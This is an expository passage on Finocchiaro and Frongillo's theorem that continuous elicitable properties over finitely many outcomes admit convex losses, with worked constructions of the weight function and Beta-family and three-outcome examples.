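# Finocchiaro and Frongillo on convex elicitation of continuous properties

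## Loss functions, the statistics they elicit, and why convexity matters

Finocchiaro and Frongillo (2018), in *Convex Elicitation of Continuous Properties*, proved that when there are finitely many possible outcomes and mild smoothness conditions hold, every continuous real-valued statistic that can be elicited by some loss function can also be elicited by a convex one. Their proof is constructive, so it shows how to build the convex loss.

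A loss function assigns a penalty to a prediction once the outcome is known. It elicits a statistic, such as the mean, if reporting the statistic's true value is the only way to minimize the expected penalty. Economists, statisticians and machine learning researchers all study how to design such loss functions. The mathematics is the same whether the report comes from a paid forecaster or an algorithm fitted to data.

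Finocchiaro (2022), in *Designing Consistent and Convex Surrogates for General Prediction Tasks*, gives an example of a plausible payment rule that rewards exaggeration. A meteorologist who forecasts a p per cent chance of rain gets p dollars if it rains and 100 − p dollars if it stays dry. Suppose she believes the chance is 70%. Her expected pay is 0.7p + 0.3(100 − p) = 30 + 0.4p, which grows with p, so she does best to announce 100%. A penalty equal to the squared distance between her forecast probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for dry) would make 70% her best forecast.

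### Properties, reports and losses

Y is the set of possible outcomes, which is finite in the 2018 theorem, and p is a probability distribution over those outcomes. A property Γ assigns a value to each distribution, as the mean does. The report r is the value that the forecaster or model gives, and the loss L(r, y) is the penalty for reporting r when outcome y occurs. A loss elicits Γ if, for every distribution p, the true value Γ(p) is the only report that minimises the expected loss. A property is elicitable if some loss elicits it. It is convex elicitable if some loss that elicits it is also convex in r for every outcome, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the loss curve never lies below the curve.

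Squared loss elicits the mean. To see why, expand the expected loss:

E[(r − Y)²] = r² − 2r E[Y] + E[Y²]

The derivative of the expected squared loss with respect to the report r is 2r − 2E[Y]. It is negative when r is below the mean E[Y] and positive when r is above it, so the expected loss falls until r reaches the mean and then rises. With absolute loss, |r − y|, the best report is the median instead, which can be far from the mean. For example, if the outcomes 0, 1 and 10 have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the best report is 3.3 under squared loss and 1 under absolute loss.

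People who evaluate forecasts often overlook this. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated the consequences with 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the process that generated the prices and reported the true conditional mean each day. Another always said 5, and a third always said 0.05. The informed forecaster had the lowest average squared error, 5.07, against 22.73 for the one who said 5 and 7.61 for the one who said 0.05. But the forecaster who always said 0.05 had a slightly lower average absolute error than the informed one, 0.96 to 0.97, because absolute error rewards reporting the median rather than the mean.

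### Which statistics have a loss at all

The variance is the standard example of a statistic that no loss elicits. It is 0 when the outcome is certain to be 0 or certain to be 1, but 1/4 when a fair coin decides between them. If a loss L elicited the variance, the report r = 0 would minimise both L(r, 0) and L(r, 1). It would then also minimise their average, which is the expected loss for the fair coin. So the best report for the coin would be 0, even though its variance is 1/4.

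The argument carries over to any property. A level set is the set of all distributions that share one value of the property. If a report t is optimal under two distributions, it is optimal under every mixture of them, because the expected loss under a mixture is the same mixture of the two expected losses. Every mixture therefore also has the value t, so the level sets of an elicitable property are convex. Osband established this in 1985, and Navas (2026) gives essentially this short proof in *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry*. Like the variance, conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure of financial risk based on the average of the worst outcomes, is not elicitable because its level sets are not convex. One can still obtain the variance by eliciting E[Y] and E[Y²] and computing it from them, which is called indirect elicitation.

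Osband's other lasting idea was the identification function. In the calculation for the mean, we found where the derivative of the expected loss crosses zero. An identification function V(r, y) is roughly the derivative of the loss before taking the expectation. By definition, its expected value is zero exactly when r is the true value of the property. It is oriented if its expected value is positive exactly when the report r is too high. For the mean, squared loss has derivative 2(r − y), and dropping the factor of 2 leaves V(r, y) = r − y. For a ratio of two expectations, E[a(Y)]/E[b(Y)] with b positive, we can take V(r, y) = r·b(y) − a(y).

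If a property has an identification function V, each of its level sets is a flat slice through the space of distributions, because for a fixed r, the condition that V has expected value zero is a single linear equation in the probabilities. Frongillo and Kash (2018), in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, draw this for the outcomes −1, 0 and 1, where the distributions fill a triangle. The level sets of the mean are parallel straight segments across the triangle, while those of the variance are curved, so no linear equation describes them.

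Osband also found the general form of the losses that elicit a given property. Under a mild regularity assumption, every such loss is an integral of a weighted identification function:

L(r, y) = ∫ λ(x) V(x, y) dx, from a fixed starting point r₀ up to r,

plus, if one likes, a term that depends on y alone and has no effect on the best report. Here λ is a positive weight function of the report. It stretches or shrinks V without moving the point where its expected value is zero, which is why changing λ changes the penalties and leaves the elicited property alone. In the case of the mean, λ = 2 gives squared loss, and other choices of λ give other losses for the mean.

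In 2008 Lambert, Pennock and Shoham, working independently of Osband, studied the case of finitely many outcomes. They rediscovered the convexity of level sets and a one-dimensional version of the integral formula, and Gneiting credits them with the word "elicitable". Gneiting, whose setting allows infinitely many outcomes, still listed the converse, that convex level sets guarantee a loss, as an open question. For finitely many outcomes, Lambert's work established that a continuous, nowhere locally constant property with convex level sets is elicitable and has a continuous, bounded and oriented identification function. Nowhere locally constant means that the property is not constant on any open set of distributions.

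Lambert had also tried to cover infinite outcome sets, but Steinwart, Pasin and colleagues (2014), in *Elicitation and Identification of Properties*, found a serious error in that part of the proof and had to use a different approach. Their theorem shows that, for both finite and infinite outcome sets, having convex level sets, being identifiable and being elicitable are equivalent for a continuous property that satisfies a similar condition against local constancy. The equivalence can fail without continuity. The mode can jump when the distribution barely changes, and Frongillo and Kash point out that it is not elicitable in general even though it has convex level sets.

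Steinwart and colleagues also proved that, for every property their theorem covers, there is a loss whose expected value strictly increases as the report r moves away from the true value in either direction. This follows from orientation, because the expected value of V is negative below the true value and positive above it, so its integral first falls and then rises.

### Why one valley is not enough

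If every distribution already gives an expected loss with one valley, it isn't obvious why anyone should want convexity as well. The reason lies in how machine learning uses losses. Empirical risk minimisation, the standard way to fit a predictive model, takes training examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ) and looks for the model h that minimises the average loss

(1/m) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ).

With enough data and a flexible enough class of models, h(x) approaches the value of the elicited property for the distribution of outcomes given input x. Steinwart and colleagues describe the elicitable properties as exactly those that such methods can estimate. But elicitability only concerns where the minimum lies, and finding it is a separate problem.

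The difficulty is that each training example gets its own report. With a single weight w, the reports might be wx₁ for one example and wx₂ for another, which change at different rates as w varies. The average loss is then a sum of curves stretched by different amounts, and a sum of curves with one valley each can have several valleys.

Auer, Herbster and Warmuth, in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*, give an example with only two data points. Their model computes wx, applies the logistic function σ, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and compares the result with the target by squared loss. With z = wx as the report, the loss is (σ(z) − y)². This loss elicits the log-odds of the mean, since the expected loss is smallest exactly where σ(z) equals E[Y], and for any one distribution it has only one local minimum. But when the input 10 has target 0.55 and the input 0.7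 has target 0.25, the total loss has one minimum of about 0.06 near w = 0.01 and another of about 0.30 near w = −1.57. A low hump, peaking at about 0.32, separates them. Gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step downhill, would settle at the higher minimum if it started from w = −1.

Auer and colleagues show that the number of local minima can grow exponentially with the number of weights. They plot an error surface for ten two-dimensional examples that has 25 local minima.

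A sum of convex functions, by contrast, is convex, and every local minimum of a convex function is global. For the logistic model, the already familiar fix is to replace squared loss with entropic loss (also called log loss), which elicits the same log-odds and is convex in z. In Osband's formula, both losses use the identification function V(z, y) = σ(z) − y and differ only in the weight λ. Squared loss has λ(z) = 2σ′(z), which approaches zero as z becomes large in either direction and leaves the loss nearly flat there. Entropic loss has λ(z) = 1. The choice of λ alone therefore determines whether the fitting problem is convex or may have several local minima.

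The benefit of convexity depends on the model. If the report is linear in the parameters, as wx is, then a loss that is convex in the report is also convex in the parameters, and standard algorithms can find the best fit efficiently. Otherwise, the loss may not be convex in the parameters. In the logistic example, if the report is σ(wx) instead of wx, squared loss is convex in the report, but the total loss as a function of w is unchanged and still has two local minima.

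A convex loss makes fitting tractable for linear models, but it does not guarantee this for neural networks. *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks* (2015) considers losses that are convex in the network's predictions, such as squared loss and cross-entropy, and describes the resulting objective in the weights as highly non-convex. According to *Local minima of the empirical risk in high dimension* (2025), people in many modern applications settle for a local minimum that gradient descent or a similar method can reach.

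### The gap in 2018

Before 2018, researchers had convex losses for several familiar properties. Squared loss covered the mean and other expected values, and a weighted squared loss covered ratios of expectations. Pinball loss, which penalises overestimates and underestimates at separate constant rates, covered the median and other quantiles. Convexity was also well studied in classification, where support vector machines minimise a convex loss over real-valued scores and then keep only the sign of the score, reaching a discrete answer indirectly. But Finocchiaro and Frongillo knew of no earlier result on convex losses that directly elicit continuous properties in general.

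The integral formula describes every loss for a given property, so the question of convexity becomes one about the weight λ. A loss of that form is convex in r exactly when, for every outcome y, λ(r)V(r, y) never decreases as r grows. Even for a simple property, only some weights satisfy this condition. For positive outcomes, Gneiting notes that (r − y)²/r² and y(r − y)² both elicit the ratio E[Y²]/E[Y]. Differentiating them gives the same identification function, V(r, y) = y(r − y), with weights 2/r³ and 2 respectively. The second loss is convex. The first becomes concave once r exceeds 1.5y and flattens out towards 1, so making a large overestimate even larger adds little more loss.

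In that example a constant weight makes the loss convex, because V increases with r for every outcome. For a general property, V may increase for some outcomes and decrease over part of the range for others. The same λ must work for every outcome, and a weight that corrects the slope of λV for one outcome can make it negative for another. The characterisations by Osband, Lambert, and Steinwart and colleagues guarantee that positive weights yield losses that elicit the property, but they do not show whether any of those weights makes the loss convex.

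## The theorem and the conditions it needs

Nearly all continuous properties have a weight that makes the loss convex. Let Y be a finite set of outcomes, and let Γ be a continuous, nowhere locally constant property defined on all probability distributions over Y. Finocchiaro and Frongillo proved that Γ is convex elicitable if it has a bounded, oriented identification function V(r, y) that, for each outcome y, meets a smoothness condition as a function of the report r.

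The smoothness condition applies to reports strictly inside the range of Γ. Each V(·, y) must be continuous there, and continuously differentiable with a finite derivative except perhaps at finitely many reports. It must also never decrease on some small interval around any report where it is zero.

Lambert's earlier result already gives a continuous, bounded and oriented V for every elicitable property of this kind, so the only new assumption is the rest of the smoothness condition.

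Each assumption still has a job in the proof:

- Γ has to be defined on all distributions because the argument looks at distributions where one outcome is certain, and at mixtures of two of these.
- Continuity means that Γ cannot skip values as the mixture changes.
- Finocchiaro and Frongillo describe the ban on locally constant properties as bookkeeping, since one could always merge different reports afterwards. It also guarantees that the functions V(·, y) are never all zero at the same report.
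- Orientation fixes the sign of V, so that integrating it gives a loss with a minimum at the true value and not a maximum. Boundedness stops V from blowing up near the ends of the range.
- Derivatives matter because the proof finds λ by comparing slopes. A few kinks do no harm: if a continuous function increases on both sides of a kink, it increases through the kink as well.

The requirement about zeros comes from the product rule, (λV)′ = λ′V + λV′. Near a zero of V, λ′V is small unless λ′ is large, so if V sloped downwards there, λ might have to change arbitrarily fast to compensate.

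### Why ratios of expectations suggest the result

With more than three outcomes, the triangle of distributions becomes a higher-dimensional simplex, and the level sets of a continuous elicitable property are hyperplane slices of that simplex rather than line segments.

For a ratio of expectations over three outcomes, E[φ(Y)]/E[ψ(Y)] with ψ positive, the level set for the value r is the segment where E[φ(Y)] = r·E[ψ(Y)] in the triangle of probability distributions. Extended beyond the triangle, these segments all pass through the point where both expectations are zero, which lies outside the triangle because ψ is positive. The level sets therefore spread out from that point like a fan. If ψ is constant, as it is for the mean, the segments are parallel instead. The level sets of a general continuous property need not share a meeting point, but over a short range of values they look much like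 part of a fan. This is roughly what Finocchiaro and Frongillo mean when they write that every continuous property looks locally like a ratio of expectations.

Ratios of expectations are easy to elicit with a convex loss. The identification function V(r, y) = ψ(y)r − φ(y) is linear in r with slope ψ(y) > 0, so it increases in r for every outcome y. A constant weight is therefore enough, and λ = 1 gives the loss ½ψ(y)r² − φ(y)r, which is convex in r.

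Their Proposition 1 extends this to any continuous property that consists of finitely many ratios of expectations, each covering its own range of values. Expectiles, which Steinwart and colleagues study as measures of financial risk, are a natural example. The 0.75-expectile is the best report under squared error when underestimates cost three times as much as overestimates. Take the outcomes 0, 1 and 10. The values of V are:

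| Report | V(r, 0) | V(r, 1) | V(r, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 < r < 1 | r | 3(r − 1) | 3(r − 10) |
| 1 < r < 10 | r | r − 1 | 3(r − 10) |

Each row is the identification function of a ratio of expectations. If the outcomes have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the expectile falls in the upper range and equals (0.3·1 + 3·0.3·10)/(0.4 + 0.3 + 3·0.3), or about 5.8. The mean is 3.3.

At r = 1 both rows give 1, 0 and −27, so the pieces meet. If we had divided the whole lower row by 3, it would still identify the same ratio, but at r = 1 it would give 1/3, 0 and −9, and V would jump. Multiplying that row by 3 removes the jump. Such a constant always exists, because both pieces have the same level set where they meet. Two linear equations that describe the same slice through the simplex must have proportional coefficients, and orientation makes the factor positive. Multiplying a piece by a positive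 constant leaves it increasing in r, so once all the pieces are joined, every V(·, y) is continuous and increasing over the whole range, and its integral is convex.

Finocchiaro and Frongillo suggest, only as intuition, that the result might hold for continuous properties in general because a growing number of ratios can approximate a general property increasingly well. Their proof does not take this limit.

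### One weight for every outcome

The proof starts from a question that doesn't involve probability. Given a finite collection of functions on an interval, when is there a single positive function λ such that λf is increasing for every f in the collection? Proposition 2 gives three conditions that together are sufficient: the smoothness condition, a single-crossing condition and a ratio condition. The theorem assumes the first, and the functions V(·, y) automatically satisfy the other two.

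The single-crossing condition requires each function to be bounded and to have at most one zero, where it changes from negative to positive. A function without a zero must have the same sign everywhere. At every report, at least one function in the collection must be non-zero.

To see why the functions V(·, y) satisfy this, suppose that outcome y is certain. The expected value of V is then V(r, y), which is zero exactly when r is the value of Γ for that outcome. Γ has only one value there, so V(·, y) has at most one zero. Because V is oriented, V(·, y) is negative for reports below that zero and positive for reports above it. If there is no zero inside the range, V(·, y) cannot change sign, because it is continuous. If V(r, y) were zero for every outcome at the same r, its expected value would be zero under every distribution. Γ would then equal r everywhere, which contradicts the assumption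 that it is nowhere locally constant.

Single crossing is not enough to guarantee a suitable λ. A growing λ can offset a downward slope where a function is positive, but λ has to shrink to do so where the function is negative. These requirements can conflict when one function f is positive and another function g is negative at the same report. For example, let f(r) = 1 and g(r) = −r for r between 0 and 1. For λf to increase, λ must increase, but for λg to increase, λ(r)·r must decrease, which is impossible if λ is positive and increasing.

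The ratio condition rules out such conflicts by requiring g/f to be increasing on any interval where f > 0 > g. No λ could work without this condition, because if λf is positive and increasing while λg is negative and increasing, then their ratio (λg)/(λf) = g/f must also increase. The example above fails the condition because g/f = −r decreases.

Finocchiaro and Frongillo derive the ratio condition for identification functions by mixing two outcomes. Suppose V(r, y₀) > 0 > V(r, y₁) for every r in some interval. Because V is oriented, each of these reports is too high if y₀ is certain and too low if y₁ is certain. If y₁ has probability α and y₀ has probability 1 − α, then Γ moves continuously from a value below these reports to a value above them as α goes from 0 to 1, so it equals each report for some α.

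It passes through each report only once. For a fixed r, the expected value of V is

(1 − α)V(r, y₀) + αV(r, y₁),

which falls in a straight line from a positive number to a negative one as α grows. It is therefore zero for exactly one α, which we can write as α(r). A continuous path that starts below the interval, ends above it and takes each value in between only once can never turn back. So Γ rises with α across the interval, and α(r) rises with r. Setting the expected value to zero and rearranging gives

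V(r, y₁)/V(r, y₀) = −(1 − α(r))/α(r) = 1 − 1/α(r).

As r grows, α(r) grows and 1/α(r) shrinks, so the ratio increases, as the condition requires.

The mean of a 0-or-1 outcome is the simplest case. Here V(r, 0) = r and V(r, 1) = r − 1. The mean equals the probability of outcome 1, so α(r) = r, and the ratio is (r − 1)/r = 1 − 1/r. It rises from −3 at r = 0.25 to −1 at r = 0.5 and −1/3 at r = 0.75.

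The same calculation shows why 1 and −r cannot be the values of an oriented identification function for two outcomes. Solving (1 − α) − αr = 0 gives α = 1/(1 + r), which falls as r rises, so shifting probability towards the outcome with the higher value would lower the property.

If all three conditions hold, Proposition 2 gives a positive function λ that makes λV(·, y) strictly increasing for every outcome y. Integrating λV(·, y) gives a loss that is convex for every outcome, and because λ is positive, the loss still elicits Γ.

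### Two ways to check the conditions

A condition on V can be awkward to check when one has only a loss or a formula for the property. Two corollaries help with this.

Suppose a loss, convex or not, elicits a continuous, nowhere locally constant property and has bounded, continuous first and second derivatives. If the derivative of the expected loss is zero at no more than one report for every distribution, Corollary 1 shows that the derivative of the loss can serve as V and that the property is convex elicitable. In the logistic example, the loss is (σ(z) − y)². Let the possible outcomes be 0.05 and 0.95, so that the log-odds of the mean stay between about −2.94 and 2.94. The loss is not convex in z, but its expected value has only one stationary point. The corollary therefore guarantees that some convex loss elicits the same log-odds, and entropic loss is an example.

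Corollary 2 starts from the property itself and makes stronger assumptions about it. Γ must be nowhere locally constant, with a bounded first derivative that is never zero and a bounded second derivative. It must also be possible to choose, for each value r, a distribution p̂(r) with that value, in such a way that p̂(r) varies differentiably with r. For such a property, the following six statements are equivalent:

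1. Every level set is convex.
2. For each value, the distributions with a lower value form a convex set, and so do those with a higher value.
3. The property has a bounded, oriented identification function.
4. Some loss elicits the property.
5. Some non-negative loss elicits it and is locally Lipschitz, meaning that its slope stays bounded on any bounded stretch of reports.
6. Some convex loss elicits it.

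Steinwart and colleagues had already proved, under weaker assumptions, that the first five conditions are equivalent. Finocchiaro and Frongillo show that the sixth is equivalent to them too. For smooth properties, the shape of the level sets therefore determines whether a convex loss exists. If the level sets are flat slices, one does, and if they are curved, no loss of any kind elicits the property.

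The proof of Corollary 2 also gives a formula for V. Up to a sign, V(r, y) is the rate at which Γ changes as one moves from p̂(r) towards the distribution where y is certain. With the sign that makes V oriented,

V(r, y) = ∇Γ(p̂(r)) · (p̂(r) − δ_y),

where ∇Γ is the gradient of Γ and δ_y is the distribution where y is certain. For the mean, this gives the familiar r − y. The assumptions about derivatives of Γ ensure that this V is smooth enough for the main theorem.

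### "Every" or "essentially every"

In the abstract on the NeurIPS website, Finocchiaro and Frongillo write that a convex loss can elicit "every elicitable real-valued property" when there are finitely many outcomes. In the full text, the abstract has "essentially every" instead. The second wording is accurate, because the theorem requires continuity and smoothness as well as elicitability.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a property that fails them may still have a convex loss. For example, let u be a continuous, strictly increasing function with infinitely many kinks in a bounded range, and let V(r, y) = u(r) − y. V identifies the property whose value r satisfies u(r) = E[Y]. V has too many kinks for the theorem, but it increases in r for every outcome y, so integrating it with respect to r gives a convex loss.

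The median is a more familiar case. With outcomes 0 and 1, the median is 0 when outcome 1 has probability below 1/2 and jumps to 1 when that probability rises above 1/2. The distributions with median 0 fill half of the simplex, so no single linear equation can pick them out, and the median is not identifiable. *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (2018) notes more generally that elicitable properties with finitely many values are not identifiable.

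Yet absolute loss, |r − y|, is convex. When both outcomes have probability 0.5, its expected value is 0.5 for every report between 0 and 1, so no report is uniquely best, and absolute loss fails the 2018 paper's definition of elicitation. Other definitions allow ties. Frongillo and Kash mention a version in which the property is the whole set of best reports, and *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025) requires only that the true value be one of the best reports. Under either definition, absolute loss elicits the median. The losses from the main theorem never produce ties, because each λV(·, y) is strictly increasing, which makes the loss strictly convex.

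Properties with finitely many values need a different treatment. Khurana, Kimpara and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Conditions for Differentiable Surrogate Losses*, consider ordinal regression, where the answer is one of several ordered categories and the penalty is its distance from the correct one, so the best answer is a median. They construct a convex, differentiable loss for a real-valued report and a link that converts the report into a category. Their construction works whenever the level sets can be ordered so that each meets the next along a hyperplane slice. For the median of the outcomes 0, 1 and 10, those slices are the distributions that give outcome 0 probability 1/2 and those that give outcome 10 probability 1/2.

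## How the convex loss is built, with two worked examples

The construction has three steps: finding an oriented identification function V for the property, choosing a positive weight λ that makes λ(r)V(r, y) increase with r for every outcome y, and integrating λV to get the convex loss. Nearly all the difficulty is in choosing λ, because V usually comes from differentiating a known loss or rearranging the definition of the property, and a computer can do the integral numerically.

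### Two functions

Suppose there are only two functions, f and g, with f > 0 > g at every report in some interval. Finocchiaro and Frongillo choose

λ = (−fg)^(−1/2) = 1/√(−fg).

Multiplying out gives

λf = √(−f/g) and λg = −√(−g/f).

The ratio condition makes g/f increase with r. Since g/f is negative, −g/f is positive and decreases. Both λg = −√(−g/f) and λf = 1/√(−g/f) therefore increase with r.

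For the mean of a 0-or-1 outcome, f = r and g = r − 1. As r increases from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8, λf rises from 0.5 to 1 to 2, and λg rises from −2 to −1 to −0.5.

The formula contains a square root because it is the geometric mean of two simpler weights, 1/f and 1/(−g). The weight 1/f would turn f into the constant 1 and g into g/f, which increases. The weight 1/(−g) would turn g into the constant −1 and f into f/(−g), which also increases. Their geometric mean makes both functions increase.

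The paper, the conference poster and Finocchiaro's thesis all leave out the minus sign in front of √(−g/f). Without it, the expression is positive and decreasing.

### More than two functions

With more outcomes, it is easier to look for the growth rate of λ than for λ itself. Let h = λ′/λ, which is the derivative of log λ. By the product rule,

(λf)′ = λ′f + λf′ = λ(hf + f′).

Since λ is positive, λf increases wherever hf + f′ > 0. Dividing by f gives h > −f′/f if f is positive. For a negative function g, the division reverses the inequality and gives h < −g′/g. So h has to satisfy

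−(log f)′ < h < −(log(−g))′

for every function f that is positive at that report and every function g that is negative there. Each positive function sets a minimum growth rate for λ, and each negative function sets a maximum.

The ratio condition makes these limits compatible. The derivative of g/f is positive exactly when g′f − gf′ > 0, and dividing by the negative number fg gives −f′/f < −g′/g. With finitely many functions, the highest minimum comes from one f and the lowest maximum from one g. The ratio condition applies to that pair, so h can fit between the two limits.

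The natural choice is the midpoint of the highest minimum and the lowest maximum. Integrating it and taking the exponential gives λ:

λ(r) = exp(∫ h(x) dx), from r₀ up to r.

With only two functions, the midpoint is −½(log f + log(−g))′, and λ is again 1/√(−fg), apart from a constant factor. (The copy of the paper on Frongillo's university page has a stray minus sign in front of the midpoint. The thesis has the correct formula.)

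### Keeping the weight finite

The midpoint of the allowed range for h can go to infinity where a function crosses zero. Take the functions r and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1. For negative r, the constant function requires h > 0, and the function r requires h < 1/|r|. The midpoint is therefore 1/(2|r|), and both it and the weight λ grow without bound as r approaches zero from below. This growth is avoidable, because the weight eʳ, with h = 1, makes both functions increase over the whole interval. As r approaches zero, the upper limit rises and restricts h less, but the midpoint rises too because it is the average of the two limits.

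For identification functions, this trouble appears only at the ends of the range. At any report strictly inside the range, V is positive for at least one outcome and negative for at least one other, since otherwise that report could never be too high or could never be too low. The functions for those two outcomes keep both limits finite when the function for a third outcome crosses zero. At the ends, V may no longer take both signs. For the mean of a 0-or-1 outcome, the limits are −1/r and 1/(1 − r), so their midpoint goes to −∞ as r approaches 0 and to +∞ as r approaches 1.

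Proposition 2 covers more general collections of functions, so its proof needs a version of h that stays bounded in either case. The appendix to Finocchiaro's chapter on the theorem gives this version. Each limit moves inward by 1, or to the midpoint if that is closer, and h is the number closest to zero in the narrowed interval. This h no longer goes to infinity when one limit does.

This works because the smoothness condition stops a function from decreasing near its own zero. A function close to zero therefore sets either a lower limit on h that is zero or negative, or an upper limit that is zero or positive, and choosing h close to zero avoids conflict with either kind of limit. Other functions have moderate values of f′/f, so their limits on h are moderate too. As a result, h is bounded on every closed interval strictly inside the range, which keeps λ positive and finite there.

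The proof sets h to 0 at each kink, and both λ and λf remain continuous. The upper and lower limits can also touch at isolated reports, where λf may have zero slope, as x³ does at zero. They cannot coincide over a whole interval, so λf is still strictly increasing.

With V = r − y and a 0-or-1 outcome, the two versions of h give different losses. The narrowed interval runs from −(1 − r)/r to r/(1 − r) and contains zero, so the bounded version gives h = 0, λ = 1 and half the squared loss. The plain midpoint gives λ = 1/√(r(1 − r)) and a less familiar loss, which also results from the paper's first example.

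### The Beta family

Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, introduced a family of losses for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The slope of each loss is

V(r, y) = r^(α−1) (1 − r)^(β−1) (r − y),

where y is 0 or 1 and the parameters α and β pick out the member of the family. Log loss has α = β = 0, and squared loss has α = β = 1, up to a constant factor. Every member elicits the mean, because the factor in front of r − y is positive and works as a weight.

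To find which members are convex, write out the two outcomes separately:

V(r, 0) = r^α (1 − r)^(β−1)

V(r, 1) = −r^(α−1) (1 − r)^β

Differentiating shows that the slope of V(r, 0) has the same sign as α(1 − r) + (1 − β)r, and the slope of V(r, 1) has the same sign as (1 − α)(1 − r) + βr. As r goes from 0 to 1, the first expression changes linearly from α to 1 − β, and the second from 1 − α to β. Both expressions stay nonnegative exactly when these four endpoint values are nonnegative, so the loss is convex exactly when α and β both lie in [0, 1].

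Finocchiaro and Frongillo's example of a non-convex member has α = 1/5 and β = −1/2. For outcome 1, the slope of V has the same sign as 0.8(1 − r) − 0.5r = 0.8 − 1.3r, which is negative when r > 8/13, or about 0.62. The loss for outcome 1 is concave for reports above that value.

To repair it, take f = V(r, 0) and g = V(r, 1). Then −fg = r^(2α−1)(1 − r)^(2β−1), and the formula for two functions gives

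λ(r) = r^(1/2−α) (1 − r)^(1/2−β).

Multiplying V by this weight cancels α and β:

λ(r)V(r, y) = r^(−1/2) (1 − r)^(−1/2) (r − y).

This is the member of the family with α = β = 1/2. Up to a constant for each outcome, its integral is

L(r, y) = arcsin√|y − r| − √(r(1 − r)).

Buja and colleagues had already listed this loss and described it as intermediate between log loss and squared loss. If the outcome is 0, the loss for reporting r = 1 is π/2, or about 1.57, whereas log loss would be infinite. But its slope becomes infinite at r = 1, unlike that of squared loss.

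The paper, the poster and the thesis print the exponents on r and 1 − r as +1/2 instead of −1/2. This must be a slip, because their weight λ and final loss are correct. For outcome 0, the derivative of arcsin√r is 1/(2√(r(1 − r))), and the derivative of √(r(1 − r)) is (1 − 2r)/(2√(r(1 − r))). Their difference is √(r/(1 − r)), which matches the exponents −1/2. Exponents of +1/2 would correspond to α = β = 3/2, for which the loss is not convex.

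In the formula, multiplying V by any positive function of r divides λ by the same function, so λV stays the same. This is why the starting values of α and β cancel, and why the formula leads to the same loss whichever member of the family one starts from.

Replacing the weight can be a drawback if someone chose the original on purpose. Buja and colleagues concentrate the weight around a probability threshold that matters for a decision, which helps when the model is too simple to fit the probabilities everywhere. They simulated 4,000 points whose true classification boundaries were non-parallel straight lines. A linear model fitted with weight concentrated around a probability of 0.3 came close to the true boundary at 0.3. The same model fitted with log loss gave a boundary roughly parallel to the one at 0.5. Weights that peak this way have α and β above 1, so the losses are not convex in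 r. Using the weight from the formula instead would make the loss convex but remove the emphasis on the threshold.

Another way to make the loss convex is to keep the penalties and change the scale of the report. Suppose the forecaster reports a number v that grows with r at the rate r^(α−1)(1 − r)^(β−1). By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to v is r − y, which increases with v, so the loss is convex in v. *The Convexity and Design of Composite Multiclass Losses* (Reid, Williamson and Sun, 2012) extends this idea to any number of classes, showing that a suitable change of scale makes any proper loss convex. A proper loss is one whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability distribution.

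Whether a loss is convex depends on the scale of the report. Buja and colleagues found that, with log-odds as the report, a member of the Beta family is convex exactly when α and β both lie in [−1, 0]. Log loss is the only member that is convex in both the probability and the log-odds. Finocchiaro and Frongillo's method changes the penalties rather than the scale, so the report remains the property itself.

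The theorem requires V to be bounded, so it does not apply to most of these identification functions. For example, when α = 1/5 and β = −1/2, V(r, 0) goes to infinity as r approaches 1. The theorem still covers the mean, because r − y is a bounded identification function for it.

### A property with three outcomes

The Beta example only produces a new loss for the mean, which already had a convex one. Finocchiaro and Frongillo's other example is a property of three outcomes, 1, 2 and 3, whose obvious identification function does not give a convex loss:

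V(r, 1) = r − 1, V(r, 2) = 1/2 + r − r², V(r, 3) = r.

Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities of the outcomes. They add up to 1, so the expected value of V is r − p₁ + p₂/2 − p₂r². Setting it to zero gives

p₂r² − r + p₁ − p₂/2 = 0.

The property is the smaller root of this equation:

Γ(p) = (1 − √(1 − 4p₁p₂ + 2p₂²)) / (2p₂),

or simply p₁ when p₂ = 0. The larger root is always above 1 and so outside the range. For the probabilities 0.55, 0.20 and 0.25, the square root is √0.64 = 0.8, and Γ = 0.2/0.4 = 1/2. If outcome 1 is certain, Γ is 1, and if outcome 3 is certain, it is 0. If outcome 2 is certain, it is (1 − √3)/2, or about −0.366, which is the lowest possible value.

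V(r, 1) and V(r, 3) increase throughout the range, but V(r, 2) has slope 1 − 2r, so it decreases when r > 1/2. Integrating V directly would therefore make the loss for outcome 2 concave when r > 1/2.

The tightest limits on h come from V(r, 2), which is positive, and V(r, 1), which is negative:

(2r − 1)/(1/2 + r − r²) < h(r) < 1/(1 − r).

The bounded version of h from the proof is awkward even here. It equals r/(1 − r) for negative reports, 0 for reports between 0 and about 0.18, the lower limit plus 1 between about 0.18 and about 0.29, the midpoint between about 0.29 and 0.5, and the lower limit plus 1 above 0.5. One then has to integrate these five pieces, take the exponential, multiply by V and integrate again.

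One of the three reviewers of Finocchiaro and Frongillo's paper called the weight in this example very complex and wrote that the proof was "not practically constructive" beyond simple cases. The reviewer also wanted a result for infinitely many outcomes. After the authors replied, the reviewer raised the score from 6 to 8.

The published paper recommends a more practical method. Finocchiaro and Frongillo suggest computing the two limits and then searching a simple class of functions, such as linear ones, for an h that fits between them. The proof works for any such h that is also continuous between the kinks and bounded on closed intervals inside the range. No constant h works for this property, because the lower limit rises to 2 as r approaches 1, while the upper limit is below 1 for negative r. But the linear function h(r) = 4r − 1 does fit, and it gives

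λ(r) = exp(2r² − r).

To check it, differentiate λV for each outcome. The derivatives are λ times the following expressions:

- **Outcome 1:** 4r² − 5r + 2. This quadratic has no real roots, so it is always positive.
- **Outcome 2:** 1/2 − r + 5r² − 4r³. It equals (r − 1/2)² + 1/4 + 4r²(1 − r), which is at least 1/4 whenever r ≤ 1.
- **Outcome 3:** 4r² − r + 1. This quadratic has no real roots either.

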